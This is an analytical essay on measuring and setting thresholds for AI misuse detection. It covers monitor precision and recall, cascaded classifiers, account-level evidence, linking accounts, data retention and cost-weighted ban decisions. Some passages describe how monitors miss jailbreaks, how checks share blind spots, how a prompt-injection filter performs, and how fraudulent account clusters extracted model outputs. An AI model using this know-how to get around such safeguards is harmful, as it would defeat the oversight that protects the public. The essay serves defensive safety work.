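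*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the precision-recall area is not always the better score when positives are rare, though many researchers conclude that it is. Correcting the order of two neighbouring cases raises the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but it raises the precision-recall area more near the top. The precision-recall area therefore suits a provider that can review only its highest-scoring accounts, but it is a poor guide for one mainly worried about attackers with low scores.

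The precision-recall area also favours groups in which positives are more common. McDermott and colleagues simulated one group with 5% positives and another with 1%. Optimising for the precision-recall area mainly helped the first group, and in one version it made the detector worse for the second. Suppose fraud is fairly common among accounts that ask about payments, while weapons work is very rare among those that ask about biology. A provider that tuned a single detector this way could get better at finding fraud but worse at finding weapons work. Providers should instead measure recall separately for each kind of harm, at the number of flags their staff can review.

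### What published figures for AI monitors imply

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes two automated checks against biological misuse of an AI agent that can browse the web and run code. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judges whether that content gives dangerous help. OpenAI measured a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 for the fast classifier. The test data represented production traffic, so this precision should roughly hold in use.

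The reasoning monitor's recall of 0.838 and precision of 0.647 are harder to interpret, because OpenAI measured them on deliberately difficult cases. Some were jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Others were on the border between high-risk and low-risk biology.

The monitor's false positive rate depends on how many of the test cases were harmful. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 were. The monitor then caught 419 of them, and for these to make up 64.7% of its flags, it must also have flagged about 229 of the 500 acceptable cases, or 46%. If only 100 of the 1,000 cases were harmful, the same calculation gives a false positive rate of 5%. Precision in production would then be:

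| Assumed harmful share of test cases | Implied false positive rate | Precision if 1 in 1,000 biology conversations is harmful | Precision if 1 in a million is harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 46% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 10% | 5% | 1.6% | 0.002% |

These estimates are almost certainly too low, because they assume every harmless conversation is as hard to classify as the harmless test cases. Most questions about biology are probably closer to homework, which the monitor should clear easily. Suppose 1 in 100 harmless conversations is as hard as the test cases, and the monitor wrongly flags 46% of these but only 1 in 10,000 of the rest. Its overall false positive rate would be about 0.5%. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful, precision would be about 15% instead of 0.2%. The hard cases are more useful for judging recall than precision, since a determined attacker is likely to try jailbreaks.

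Even a correct flag from this monitor does not show that the user is dangerous, because OpenAI's category of high-risk dual-use biology includes work that could lead to vaccines or medicines. A flag may also affect how a model responds to the user, since OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

The BELLS benchmark has the opposite weakness, because many of its harmless prompts are easy. Its 330 harmless prompts include a question about what to do after a snake bite. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) used BELLS to test 11 systems, including general chatbots that were asked whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4 caught about 87% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly flagged 6.2%, and NeMo, a specialised system from Nvidia, wrongly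 flagged 18.9%. LLM Guard, another specialised system, wrongly flagged none but missed nearly all harmful requests in plain language.

Newer models have since replaced these chatbots, but a test this small could not show that any model was accurate enough for the fictional service. By the rule of three, a detector with no false flags on 330 prompts could still have a false positive rate of 0.9%, which would mean 900,000 false flags. To show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, an evaluator would need about 300,000 harmless prompts with no false flags. Mariaccia and colleagues also left borderline prompts, such as a request for a free copy of Photoshop, out of the false positive rate because people disagree about how a system should treat them, but a real service has to decide how to handle such requests.

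More recently, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They ran it in the background on a month of Anthropic's traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Because nearly all queries are harmless, the false positive rate cannot be much higher than that. Anthropic had reported a rate of 0.38% for an earlier system, but when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of that design, it refused only 0.073% of production queries, so the new design probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

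A false-positive rate of 0.05% per query can mean a much higher rate per account. If each account sent 100 queries a month and the errors fell at random, the system would flag almost 5% of harmless accounts at least once. The errors probably cluster on certain users, such as biologists, so the share of accounts flagged would be lower. Axelsson noted a similar problem in deciding how many log records to treat as one event.

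A false positive rate also depends on what the evaluator counts as a flag. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a filter for malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. In a single test run, the false positive rate was 11.70% when cases sent to a human reviewer counted as flags, and 1.51% when only blocked cases did. Recall was 94.77% on the first definition and 0.80% on the second, so the filter sent almost all attacks to a reviewer and blocked very few itself.

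In that test, the filter sent 68.5% of the traffic to a reviewer. The published rates imply that about 70% of the test records were malicious. If nearly all the traffic were harmless, the filter would send about 10% of it to a reviewer, still far too much for a service with millions of users.

### When a false flag finds a real violation

An account wrongly flagged as dangerous may still have broken another rule. If a malware detector flags an account that sends spam, for example, the provider can act against the spammer, so the review is still useful.

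How often this happens depends on what triggers the detector. If the fictional service's 100,000 false flags fell evenly across all accounts, about 1,000 would belong to low-harm violators. But petty scams and serious intrusions can look alike, so the detector might flag 5% of low-harm violators and 0.05% of harmless accounts. The total would still be about 100,000 false flags, but about half would belong to people who had broken a rule.

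This benefit is smaller than it looks, because the service already has a detector that finds 90% of low-harm violators. If the two detectors miss people independently of each other, the existing one would have caught 45,000 of these 50,000 violators anyway. The service would catch only 5,000 more, and reviewing all the flagged accounts would take over 8,000 hours at five minutes each. The other 50,000 false flags would fall on people who had broken no rules.

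Such finds can also make the detector look better than it is. The service could truthfully report that reviewers confirmed a violation in half of the accounts flagged as dangerous, even though only 0.09% of those flagged accounts were dangerous. Polygraph screening had a similar problem. Employees sometimes admitted to things that the question was not really about, and agencies could count these admissions as either successes or failures of the test. The National Research Council's committee found no clear and stable agreement on how to judge the answers in any agency that used such screening.

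Axelsson suggested dividing intrusion detection into a separate yes-or-no decision for each type of intrusion. A provider can do something similar by recording both the violation an account was flagged for and the one the reviewer found. If the detector flags a spammer for weapons work, the provider should apply its penalty for spam. Banning the spammer for weapons work would be a wrong ban, even though the account did break a rule.

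## From single conversations to a judgement about an account

Most of the monitors described so far check one message or conversation at a time, but a ban applies to a whole account. The account is also the better place to look for serious misuse. When OpenAI studied how someone might use its models to make a biological weapon, it concluded that the person would have to keep probing them for weeks or months. The evidence would therefore be spread across many conversations.

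Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. The company's own staff might reasonably ask either question, but the combination could point to an attack. Other misuse becomes apparent only through repetition. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions users who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work.

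### How false alarms add up

Looking at more conversations also gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations (0.01%), and these errors fall at random. A harmless user with n conversations then has a chance of 1 − 0.9999ⁿ of getting at least one flag:

| Conversations | At least one false flag | At least two false flags |
|---:|---:|---:|
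| 10 | 0.1% | 0.00005% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.005% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 26% |

The fictional service's detector wrongly flags 0.1% of accounts, which is what this error rate would produce if every user had ten conversations a month. Real use is much less even. If 1% of users had 1,000 conversations each and the rest had ten, the detector would wrongly flag about 95,000 of the heavy users and about 99,000 of the other 99 million. If the service acted on every account with even one flag, almost half its mistakes would affect that 1% of users, simply because they use the service a lot.

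Requiring two flags instead of one helps considerably. Suppose a dangerous user has 20 revealing conversations and the detector catches each with a probability of 20%. The chance of at least one flag is 99%, and of at least two, 93%. For a harmless user with 1,000 conversations, requiring a second flag cuts the risk of a false alarm by a factor of 20. But a two-flag rule would miss an attacker who makes only one explicit request, so a single flag for the gravest harms should still lead to a review.

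### Adding evidence together

Counting flags treats them all as equally strong. A better account score weighs each signal by its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common the signal is among dangerous accounts than among the rest. The detector's flag, as before, multiplies the odds by 900, and each further signal multiplies them again:

odds after all signals = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3 …

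Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so software can keep a running total for each account. In this example the ratios for the second and third signals are invented:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Added to the score (log₁₀) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting odds of 1 to 999,999 | | −6.00 |
| The detector flags the account | 900 | +2.95 |
| The user paid with a banned user's card | 50 | +1.70 |
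| The user asked how to avoid a named company's security staff | 30 | +1.48 |
| **Total** | **1,350,000** | **+0.13** |

A score of zero means even odds. This account's score corresponds to a 57% chance that it is dangerous, although none of the three signals alone would have brought the chance close to that. Evidence can also lower the score. If membership of a vetted security research programme were 20 times rarer among dangerous accounts than among other accounts, it would subtract 1.30 from the score and reduce the chance to about 6%.

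Conversations without a flag count slightly in the user's favour. Suppose the detector flags 1% of the conversations in dangerous accounts and 0.01% of those in other accounts. Each flag then adds 2 to the score, and each unflagged conversation subtracts about 0.004. One flag in ten conversations raises the score by almost 2, whereas one flag in 1,000 lowers it by 2.3. Counting unflagged conversations corrects the bias against heavy users, but it would let months of ordinary office work cancel out a clear warning. The provider should therefore limit how far unflagged conversations can lower an account's score.

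The addition is correct only if the signals are independent within each group. Among harmless accounts, one signal must not make another more likely, and the same must hold among dangerous accounts.

Treating several flags on one account as independent can make a harmless user look dangerous. Suppose a detector flags four of a novelist's conversations about a thriller in which terrorists release a plague, and each flag has a likelihood ratio of 100. If the flags were independent, together they would multiply the odds that the novelist is dangerous by 100 million, from 1:1,000,000 to 100:1. But a detector that misreads the first chapter will probably misread the next. If, once the first flag has appeared, each further flag is only 1.2 times as likely in a dangerous account as in a harmless one, the four together multiply the odds by about 170, to about 1:5,800.

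Different kinds of signal can share a cause too. A security researcher might set off a malware classifier, receive many refusals and run software that scans networks, all in the course of ordinary work. OpenAI may act against accounts that repeatedly try to chain exploits (combine several software flaws into one attack) or that search for flaws on a large scale. A researcher with permission might do both. OpenAI acknowledges that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" for this kind of work and may catch people who are defending systems.

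A provider's own response can also produce signals that are not independent. For example, GPT-6 Astra applies stricter refusals to users already flagged as high risk. OpenAI's monitoring systems also take in more context for these users, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Both measures are sensible, but if the account score counted refusals or flags, it could keep rising after the first assessment even if the user's behaviour did not change.

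The fictional service can test whether false flags are independent. If they were, and all its users had ten conversations, about 45 harmless accounts a month would receive two or more. If it found 5,000 such accounts, a second flag would be roughly a hundred times weaker as evidence than the service had assumed. It could then count all the flags from one project as a single signal, or measure how often harmless accounts produce each combination of flags. It has plenty of harmless accounts to measure, but only about 100 dangerous ones, so it would have to rely partly on expert judgement to estimate how often dangerous accounts produce each combination.

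### Cheap checks first

A provider can't afford to have its best model study every conversation, so it uses a cascade. A cheap check screens everything, and a more expensive one examines only what the first passes on. OpenAI has used this design for biology since 2025 and now uses it for chemistry and cybersecurity as well. As OpenAI describes the current version, it works as follows:

1. Fast classifiers check whether a conversation is about one of the monitored subjects. Some of them read the model's activations, the numerical patterns inside it as it produces an answer.
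2. If any classifier reacts, the system sends the material to a reasoning model, which compares it with a written list of threats.
3. The system blocks the answer if the reasoning model places it in a high-risk category.
4. If an account reaches a set level of risk, it may go to a deeper automated review, and in certain cases to a person.

For some higher-risk uses, the system also pauses an answer when the activations look suspicious, and resumes it if a separate check finds nothing harmful.

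The first stage only has to recognise a topic, which is much easier for a small, fast model than recognising bad intentions. It needs high recall because later stages only check what it flags. OpenAI set the threshold of its 2025 biology classifier to catch at least 95% of biology-related content, accepting more false alarms.

Suppose the fictional service adds a second stage that recognises 80% of the dangerous accounts it examines and wrongly passes on 1% of the others:

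| | Dangerous accounts | Other accounts | Precision | Overall recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before screening | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% | 100% |
| After the first stage | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 90% |
| After the second stage | 72 | 1,000 | 6.7% | 72% |

Precision rises from less than one in a thousand to about one in 15. Even if the second stage cost 1,000 times as much per account as the first, the cascade would cost about a 500th as much as running the second stage on everyone.

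Adding stages lowers recall. The first stage misses ten of the 100 dangerous accounts, and the second misses another 18. A third stage as accurate as the second would leave about 58 dangerous accounts and ten others flagged. Precision would be 85%, but the service would miss 42 of the 100 dangerous accounts.

These figures optimistically assume that the two stages make independent errors, so that the second stage is as accurate on flagged accounts as on accounts in general. The first stage flagged the 100,000 harmless accounts because they looked dangerous, and the second may flag many of them for the same reason. If it flagged 20% of them instead of 1%, 20,000 harmless accounts would remain and precision would be 0.4%. The dangerous accounts that reach the second stage may also be the more obvious ones, which would raise its recall above 80%, but higher recall could not make up for so many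 extra false flags.

Published figures suggest that the checks often miss the same cases. OpenAI tested the whole cascade for GPT-5.6 on difficult cybersecurity cases. Checking users' prompts caught 74.9% of them, checking the model's answers caught 79.8%, and the overall figure was 80.6%, which presumably counts a case as caught if either check finds it. If the two checks made independent mistakes, both would miss only about 5% of cases. In fact both missed 19.4%, and adding the prompt check to the answer check raised the share caught by only 0.8 percentage points. In biology, both would have missed about 1% of cases if their mistakes were independent, but they missed 5.2%.

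Providers can try to make their safeguards less likely to share the same mistakes. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, in its words "to decorrelate our safeguards". This probably helps, but a plague novel could still mislead both, since they read the same text. A second stage should be more independent if it uses different evidence, such as payment records, instead of rereading the same conversation. Either way, the provider should measure the second stage's accuracy on accounts the first has already flagged.

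### Keeping an inventory of what a user has obtained

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested a detector that tracks what each user has obtained from an AI system over many sessions. Experts first list the attacks they want to detect and break each one into the components it requires. For phishing, which uses fake messages to steal passwords, the components might include an email template and a form that captures passwords.

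After each session, a language model reads the AI system's output and marks each component as present or absent. The model does not read the user's messages, because users can claim any purpose. Magnet adds the marks to the user's inventory, where a repeated component counts only once. It flags the user when the inventory contains a set fraction of the components for any one attack. A reviewer can see, for example, that a user has four of the five components for phishing, which is more useful than a score alone.

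Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two alternatives that used the same language model. One judged each session separately. The other, which they call compression, picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged those together. The test set had 336 cases, with harmless ones drawn partly from WildChat. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positives |
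|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% | 3 (1.8%) |
| Compression | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 7 (4.2%) |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 6 (3.6%) |

The false positives and Magnet's precision are calculated from the other published figures, assuming half the cases were attacks. On that assumption, Magnet caught 126 of 168 attacks, compression caught 121, and the session-by-session detector caught 75. This is good evidence for looking across sessions, but Magnet's lead of five attacks over compression is too small to show that an inventory works better.

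Magnet's precision of 95.5% depends on a test set in which half the cases were attacks. With a false positive rate of 3.6%, it would flag about 3.6 million harmless accounts at the fictional service, along with 75 dangerous ones. It would do better as the second stage of the cascade, where it would flag about 3,600 harmless accounts and 68 dangerous ones, a precision of 1.9%. This estimate is rough because the test produced only six false positives, so the actual false positive rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

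An inventory can also produce more false alarms over time because components are never removed. A web developer might build a login page for one client in March and write software that sends email for another in September, and both would stay on record. Magnet measures what users could do with what they have obtained, so it cannot tell a criminal from a tester hired by a company to send its staff fake phishing emails. Isak and Dressman recommend tracking intent as a separate signal. They tested only two kinds of attack, phishing and improvised incendiary devices. Magnet can detect only attacks that experts have already broken down, and it treats each user ID as a separate person.

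### Linking accounts

One person may have several accounts, as the attacker at Tumbler Ridge did. One account may also serve many people, as when a company builds an app on a provider's model and sends thousands of customers' requests through it. OpenAI lets such companies attach a safety identifier to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole app. Someone other than the owner may also be using an account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse through stolen business credentials, where the account banned could be the victim's.

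The largest published clusters of fake accounts come from distillation campaigns, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running such campaigns against Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges in total. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported on a larger campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, with almost 25,000 accounts and over 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match.

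The prompts did not stand out individually either. One example from Anthropic asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. This prompt became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The accounts in DeepSeek's campaign shared payment methods and sent traffic in synchronised patterns. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and other technical data sent with each request. In some cases, other companies had seen the same users on their own services.

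Searching for such links creates its own base-rate problem. The fictional service's 100 million accounts form about 5,000 trillion pairs. If the service compared them all and wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a billion, it would create 5 million false links. If it compared its accounts only with 90 it had already banned as dangerous, the same error rate would create about nine. Finding banned users who return is therefore much easier than finding unknown clusters. In either case, the service should require several matching details before it treats two accounts as linked.

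Some shared details are also much weaker evidence than others. Students at a university may share an IP address with thousands of people, whereas few strangers share a payment card. If each of the 90 banned accounts had the same IP address as 50 unrelated users, banning everyone at those addresses would remove 4,500 harmless users. A shared address should add a little to an account's score, and a reviewer should look for independent evidence before extending a ban from one account to another.

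### What a longer memory costs

All of these methods require the provider to keep some record of earlier conversations. Many business customers had arranged for zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required these customers to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models. Anthropic said its staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in controlled circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it.

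Anthropic expected its data retention rule to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests, according to a risk report quoted by Axios. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes banks, healthcare providers and law firms whose privacy obligations prevented them from adopting the models. Anthropic dropped the rule less than three months after introducing it.

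The replacement, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers, lets businesses keep the records in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of these records and sends any flags to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar system, in which OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but does not see the conversation. A customer that appeals can choose to share the conversation.

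Sending flags to the customer works well against a stolen password or a rogue employee, but poorly if the customer itself is the offender. OpenAI's version lets the provider act on a flag, but its staff would have to judge the flag without reading what caused it. This is a serious handicap because flags for rare harms are often wrong. The provider would also depend on customers to find out how precise its detector is. When OpenAI announced the system in August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not yet check the system's central privacy claim, because OpenAI had not published the technical details.

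Ordinary consumers have less choice. According to OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ*, turning off ChatGPT's memory does not turn off safety features that draw on earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one such feature, safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time to help the model answer more carefully. In May 2026 they covered only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. In OpenAI's tests, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a note could affect every later conversation that relies on it.

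Keeping conversations for only a short time protects privacy but can hide a slow attack. If a weapons project takes four months, a 30-day window covers at most about a quarter of it. A provider could delete the text and keep only a score or an inventory like Magnet's, which would reveal much less about the user. But reviewers could not check an old entry against the words that produced it, and a wrongly accused user would have no text to cite in an appeal. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short passage that triggered each serious flag, then delete the passage and the flag together after a fixed period.

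## Setting thresholds by harm and choosing the response

An account's score gives the estimated chance that the account is dangerous, such as 1 in 500. The provider must then decide whether that chance is high enough to act on and which action to take. Both decisions depend on how much harm each possible mistake would do.

### A threshold from two costs

Suppose the service can only ban an account or leave it alone, and the account has a probability p of being dangerous. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × (cost of a miss). Banning it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × (cost of a wrong ban). Banning therefore has the lower expected cost when:

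p > cost of a wrong ban ÷ (cost of a wrong ban + cost of a miss)

Doctors can use the same rule to decide whom to treat. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives it by weighing the benefit of treating a sick person against the harm of treating a healthy one.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a wrong ban. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong ban, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%.

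The cost of a miss includes only the harm that a ban would have prevented, so a ratio of 1,000 can be reasonable even when a miss could lead to deaths. Suppose an attack would do $100 million of harm, 1 in 100 dangerous users would carry one out, and a ban would stop 1 in 10 of those attacks. A miss then costs $100,000 on average. If a wrong ban does $100 of harm, the ratio is 1,000. These numbers are invented, and changing any of them moves the threshold.

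A ban needs stronger evidence when it achieves less, for example because attackers can escape it by opening a new account. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical example of the same reasoning. If a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients an equally serious side effect, only people with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack should take it. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

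At the fictional service, the two-stage cascade leaves 72 dangerous accounts and 1,000 harmless ones. An account in this group has, on average, a 6.7% chance of being dangerous. This is far above the rule's 0.1% threshold, so the rule would justify banning all 1,072 accounts, including about 14 harmless users for each dangerous one.

Each of the 100,090 accounts flagged by the first stage has a 0.09% chance of being dangerous, just below the threshold, so the rule would not justify banning them all. But the threshold depends on the service's guess that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong ban. If the service raised that guess slightly, to 1,200 times, the rule would justify banning them all, and 100,000 harmless people would lose their accounts.

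The rule also requires accurate probabilities. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's predictions by ten leaves the area under its ROC curve unchanged, yet a patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 4%. If a provider's scores were ten times too high and it set a threshold of 0.1%, it would ban accounts whose chance of being dangerous was as low as 0.01%. The provider can check for this by investigating a random sample of accounts with similar scores. If the scores are accurate, it should find about ten dangerous accounts among 1,000 scored at about 1%.

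*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends training a classifier on the data as they are, then making decisions by combining the probabilities it produces with the harm from each kind of error. A provider that does this can change a threshold without retraining its detector.

### Comparing detectors when people disagree about costs

People at the same company may disagree widely about how bad a miss is. Vickers and Elkin developed a method for such disagreements in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It scores a test by its net benefit:

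net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)

N is the number of people or accounts. The last factor, threshold ÷ (1 − threshold), converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. If missing a dangerous account does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong ban, each wrong ban offsets a thousandth of the benefit of catching one dangerous account.

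*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes 100 men, of whom 25 have aggressive prostate cancer. Doing a biopsy on every man finds all 25 cancers, but 75 of the biopsies are unnecessary. Using a new blood marker to choose who gets a biopsy finds 22 cancers, with 50 unnecessary biopsies. A doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%, which means an exchange rate of one cancer found to nine unnecessary biopsies. At that threshold, the marker is slightly worse than doing a biopsy on everyone, with a net benefit of 16.4 cancers per 100 men compared with 16.7. At a threshold of 20%, the marker is better, with a net benefit of 9.5 compared with 6.25.

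A decision curve plots net benefit over a whole range of thresholds. The table does the same for the fictional service, which could ban the accounts left after one, two or three stages of its cascade. It gives net benefit as a number of dangerous accounts instead of dividing by N:

| Cost of a miss, in wrong bans | Threshold | One stage | Two stages | Three stages |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9% | −9,910 | −28 | 57 |
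| 100 | 1% | −910 | 62 | 58 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | −10 | 71 | 58 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 80 | 72 | 58 |

A two-stage detector is best when a miss is about 70 to 5,500 times as harmful as a wrong ban. Two managers who put that ratio at 100 and 5,000 can therefore agree on the detector without resolving their disagreement about the ratio.

The method can also account for the burden of testing. In the 2016 paper, a doctor who would order at most 30 scans to find one cancer subtracts a thirtieth of a cancer found for each scan. If people carried out the service's second stage, and the service would review at most 10,000 accounts to find one dangerous one, reviewing 100,090 accounts would lower the net benefit of two stages at a ratio of 1,000 by about ten, from 71 to 61.

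### Objections to weighing expected harm

Critics can reasonably call the cost ratio a guess. Nobody has good data on how often a would-be attacker succeeds because of help from an AI model, so a ratio for biological weapons could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

Doctors also judge subjectively how much worse a missed disease is than an unnecessary procedure, but Vickers and colleagues argue that an analyst needs only a range of reasonable values. They describe a urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. He rules out thresholds below a 5% risk of such a cancer, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and he cannot imagine many patients refusing a biopsy if their risk were above 20%. An AI provider could similarly ask its staff how many harmless users they would ban to stop one attacker.

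This reply is weaker for catastrophes. The urologist's highest threshold is four times his lowest, but reasonable ratios for a biological weapon might range from 100 to 100,000. Between those extremes, the best option changes from banning 1,072 accounts to banning 100,090. The decision curve shows the staff where their disagreement matters, but they still have to resolve it.

An error in the base rate may matter less. If the service really had 20 dangerous accounts, 1.4% of the accounts left after two stages would be dangerous, and if it had 1,000, about 42% would be. Both figures are well above 0.1%, so the rule would lead to the same decision.

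#### Tiny chances of enormous harm

If the harm is large enough, the rule can justify almost any ban. Suppose an engineered pandemic would do $10 trillion of harm and a wrong ban costs $100. Banning a user would be worthwhile if it had more than a 1 in 100 billion chance of preventing the pandemic, and a provider could use this reasoning to ban every biology student. At the fictional service, once a miss does more than about 10 million times as much harm as a wrong ban, banning all 100 million users has a higher net benefit than using the detector. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting tiny chances of enormous outcomes determine decisions.

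One reply is that bans also carry a tiny chance of enormous harm. A banned biologist might otherwise have helped develop a vaccine that stopped a pandemic. A calculation that includes remote possibilities on only one side will always favour that side. But nobody knows whether the two sides roughly cancel out, so this reply shows that the calculation is unreliable without providing a better one.

A more practical reply is that no provider can estimate a chance of 1 in 100 billion. Even showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million reviews. The provider can instead set a minimum probability for severe actions, such as 1%, which it can check by investigating a few hundred accounts. This minimum is somewhat arbitrary and will sometimes protect an attacker, but it means the decision is based on evidence that someone can examine.

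#### Fairness to the people banned by mistake

Adding up harms also ignores who suffers them. In the calculation, 1,000 wrong bans do no more harm than a single miss, but each wrong ban falls on someone who did nothing dangerous and may depend on the service for work. A court would not convict a defendant on a 6.7% chance of guilt. A ban is much less serious than a conviction, but many people would object to banning someone on such weak evidence for similar reasons.

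Net benefit is the same whether wrong bans are spread at random or all fall on one profession. Spread at random, the 1,000 wrong bans would give each user a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing their account, but if they all fell within a group of 5,000 security researchers, one researcher in five would lose access.

A provider can meet this objection by capping wrong bans. It could require that at least half of the accounts it bans as dangerous are dangerous, and it could limit the share of any profession that it bans by mistake. If the fictional service could only ban or do nothing, the first cap would stop it from banning the two-stage group, but the service could still ban the three-stage group, which is 85% dangerous. Compared with banning the two-stage group, this would spare 990 harmless users but miss 14 more dangerous ones. The service would then be implicitly treating one miss as no worse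 than about 70 wrong bans. A provider should work out this ratio before adopting a cap.

Separate thresholds for each type of harm also prevent many unfair bans. Here are some invented cost ratios:

| Suspected violation | Cost of a miss, in wrong bans | Threshold for a ban |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spam | 0.5 | 67% |
| Fraud | 10 | 9% |
| Major computer intrusion | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Biological weapon | 10,000 | 0.01% |

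If the service used the 0.1% threshold for every violation, it would ban everyone, because a user picked at random has a 1% chance of being a low-harm violator. It would ban none of the 72 dangerous accounts in the two-stage group if it used the 67% threshold throughout.

Minor violations still produce most of the wrong bans. The service's detector for low-harm violations is right 90% of the time, which is enough to justify a ban for spam under these assumptions about harm. But it wrongly flags 99,000 accounts a month, so banning everyone it flags would cause 99 times as many wrong bans as banning the two-stage group. A cap on the total number of wrong bans would therefore mainly limit enforcement against minor violations.

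### A threshold for each response

So far the service has had to choose between banning a user and doing nothing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors a third option, which is to test. It derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, order a test between the two, and treat at once above the higher one.

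An AI provider has more options than that. It can make the model refuse more, ask for identification, withdraw one capability, pause the account or ban it. Each option costs a harmless user a different amount and prevents a different share of the harm. A more severe response is worthwhile when:

p ÷ (1 − p) > extra cost to a harmless user ÷ extra harm prevented

The next table uses invented figures. It sets the cost of a wrong ban at 1 and the harm that a ban prevents at 1,000:

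| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Share of that harm prevented | Use when the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stricter refusals | 0.01 | 50% | 0.002% |
| Identity check | 0.05 | 70% | 0.02% |
| Loss of one capability | 0.15 | 85% | 0.07% |
| Pause while staff investigate | 0.30 | 90% | 0.3% |
| Ban | 1.00 | 100% | 0.7% |

The threshold for a ban rises from 0.1% to 0.7% because the alternative is now a pause, which already prevents 90% of the harm. The other 10% comes from dangerous users whom the investigators wrongly clear. If they cleared 1% of dangerous users instead of 10%, the threshold for banning without an investigation would rise to about 6.5%. A provider with good investigators therefore has less reason to ban people on a score alone.

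On these figures, the fictional service should suspend one capability, perhaps advanced help with cybersecurity, for the 100,090 accounts flagged by its first stage until the second stage has checked them. The second stage clears 99,018 accounts, of which 18 are dangerous. The chance that a cleared account is dangerous falls to 0.02%, so the service can restore the capability to these accounts and keep only the stricter refusals.

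The other 1,072 accounts qualify for a ban. If the service also required at least half of its bans to be correct, it would pause these accounts and investigate them instead. It would give up about 9% of the net benefit of banning them but would spare most of the 1,000 harmless users a ban. The requirement reduces the net benefit much less than it did when the only alternative to a ban was to do nothing.

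The table leaves out warnings because a warning can show a dangerous user what the provider has noticed, which may do more harm than good. Warnings are more useful for minor violations, which people often commit out of ignorance or carelessness. Suppose a warning does a harmless user a fiftieth as much harm as a ban and stops half of the spammers. With the earlier ratio of harms for spam, the provider should warn users whose chance of being spammers is between about 7% and 80%, and ban those above 80%.

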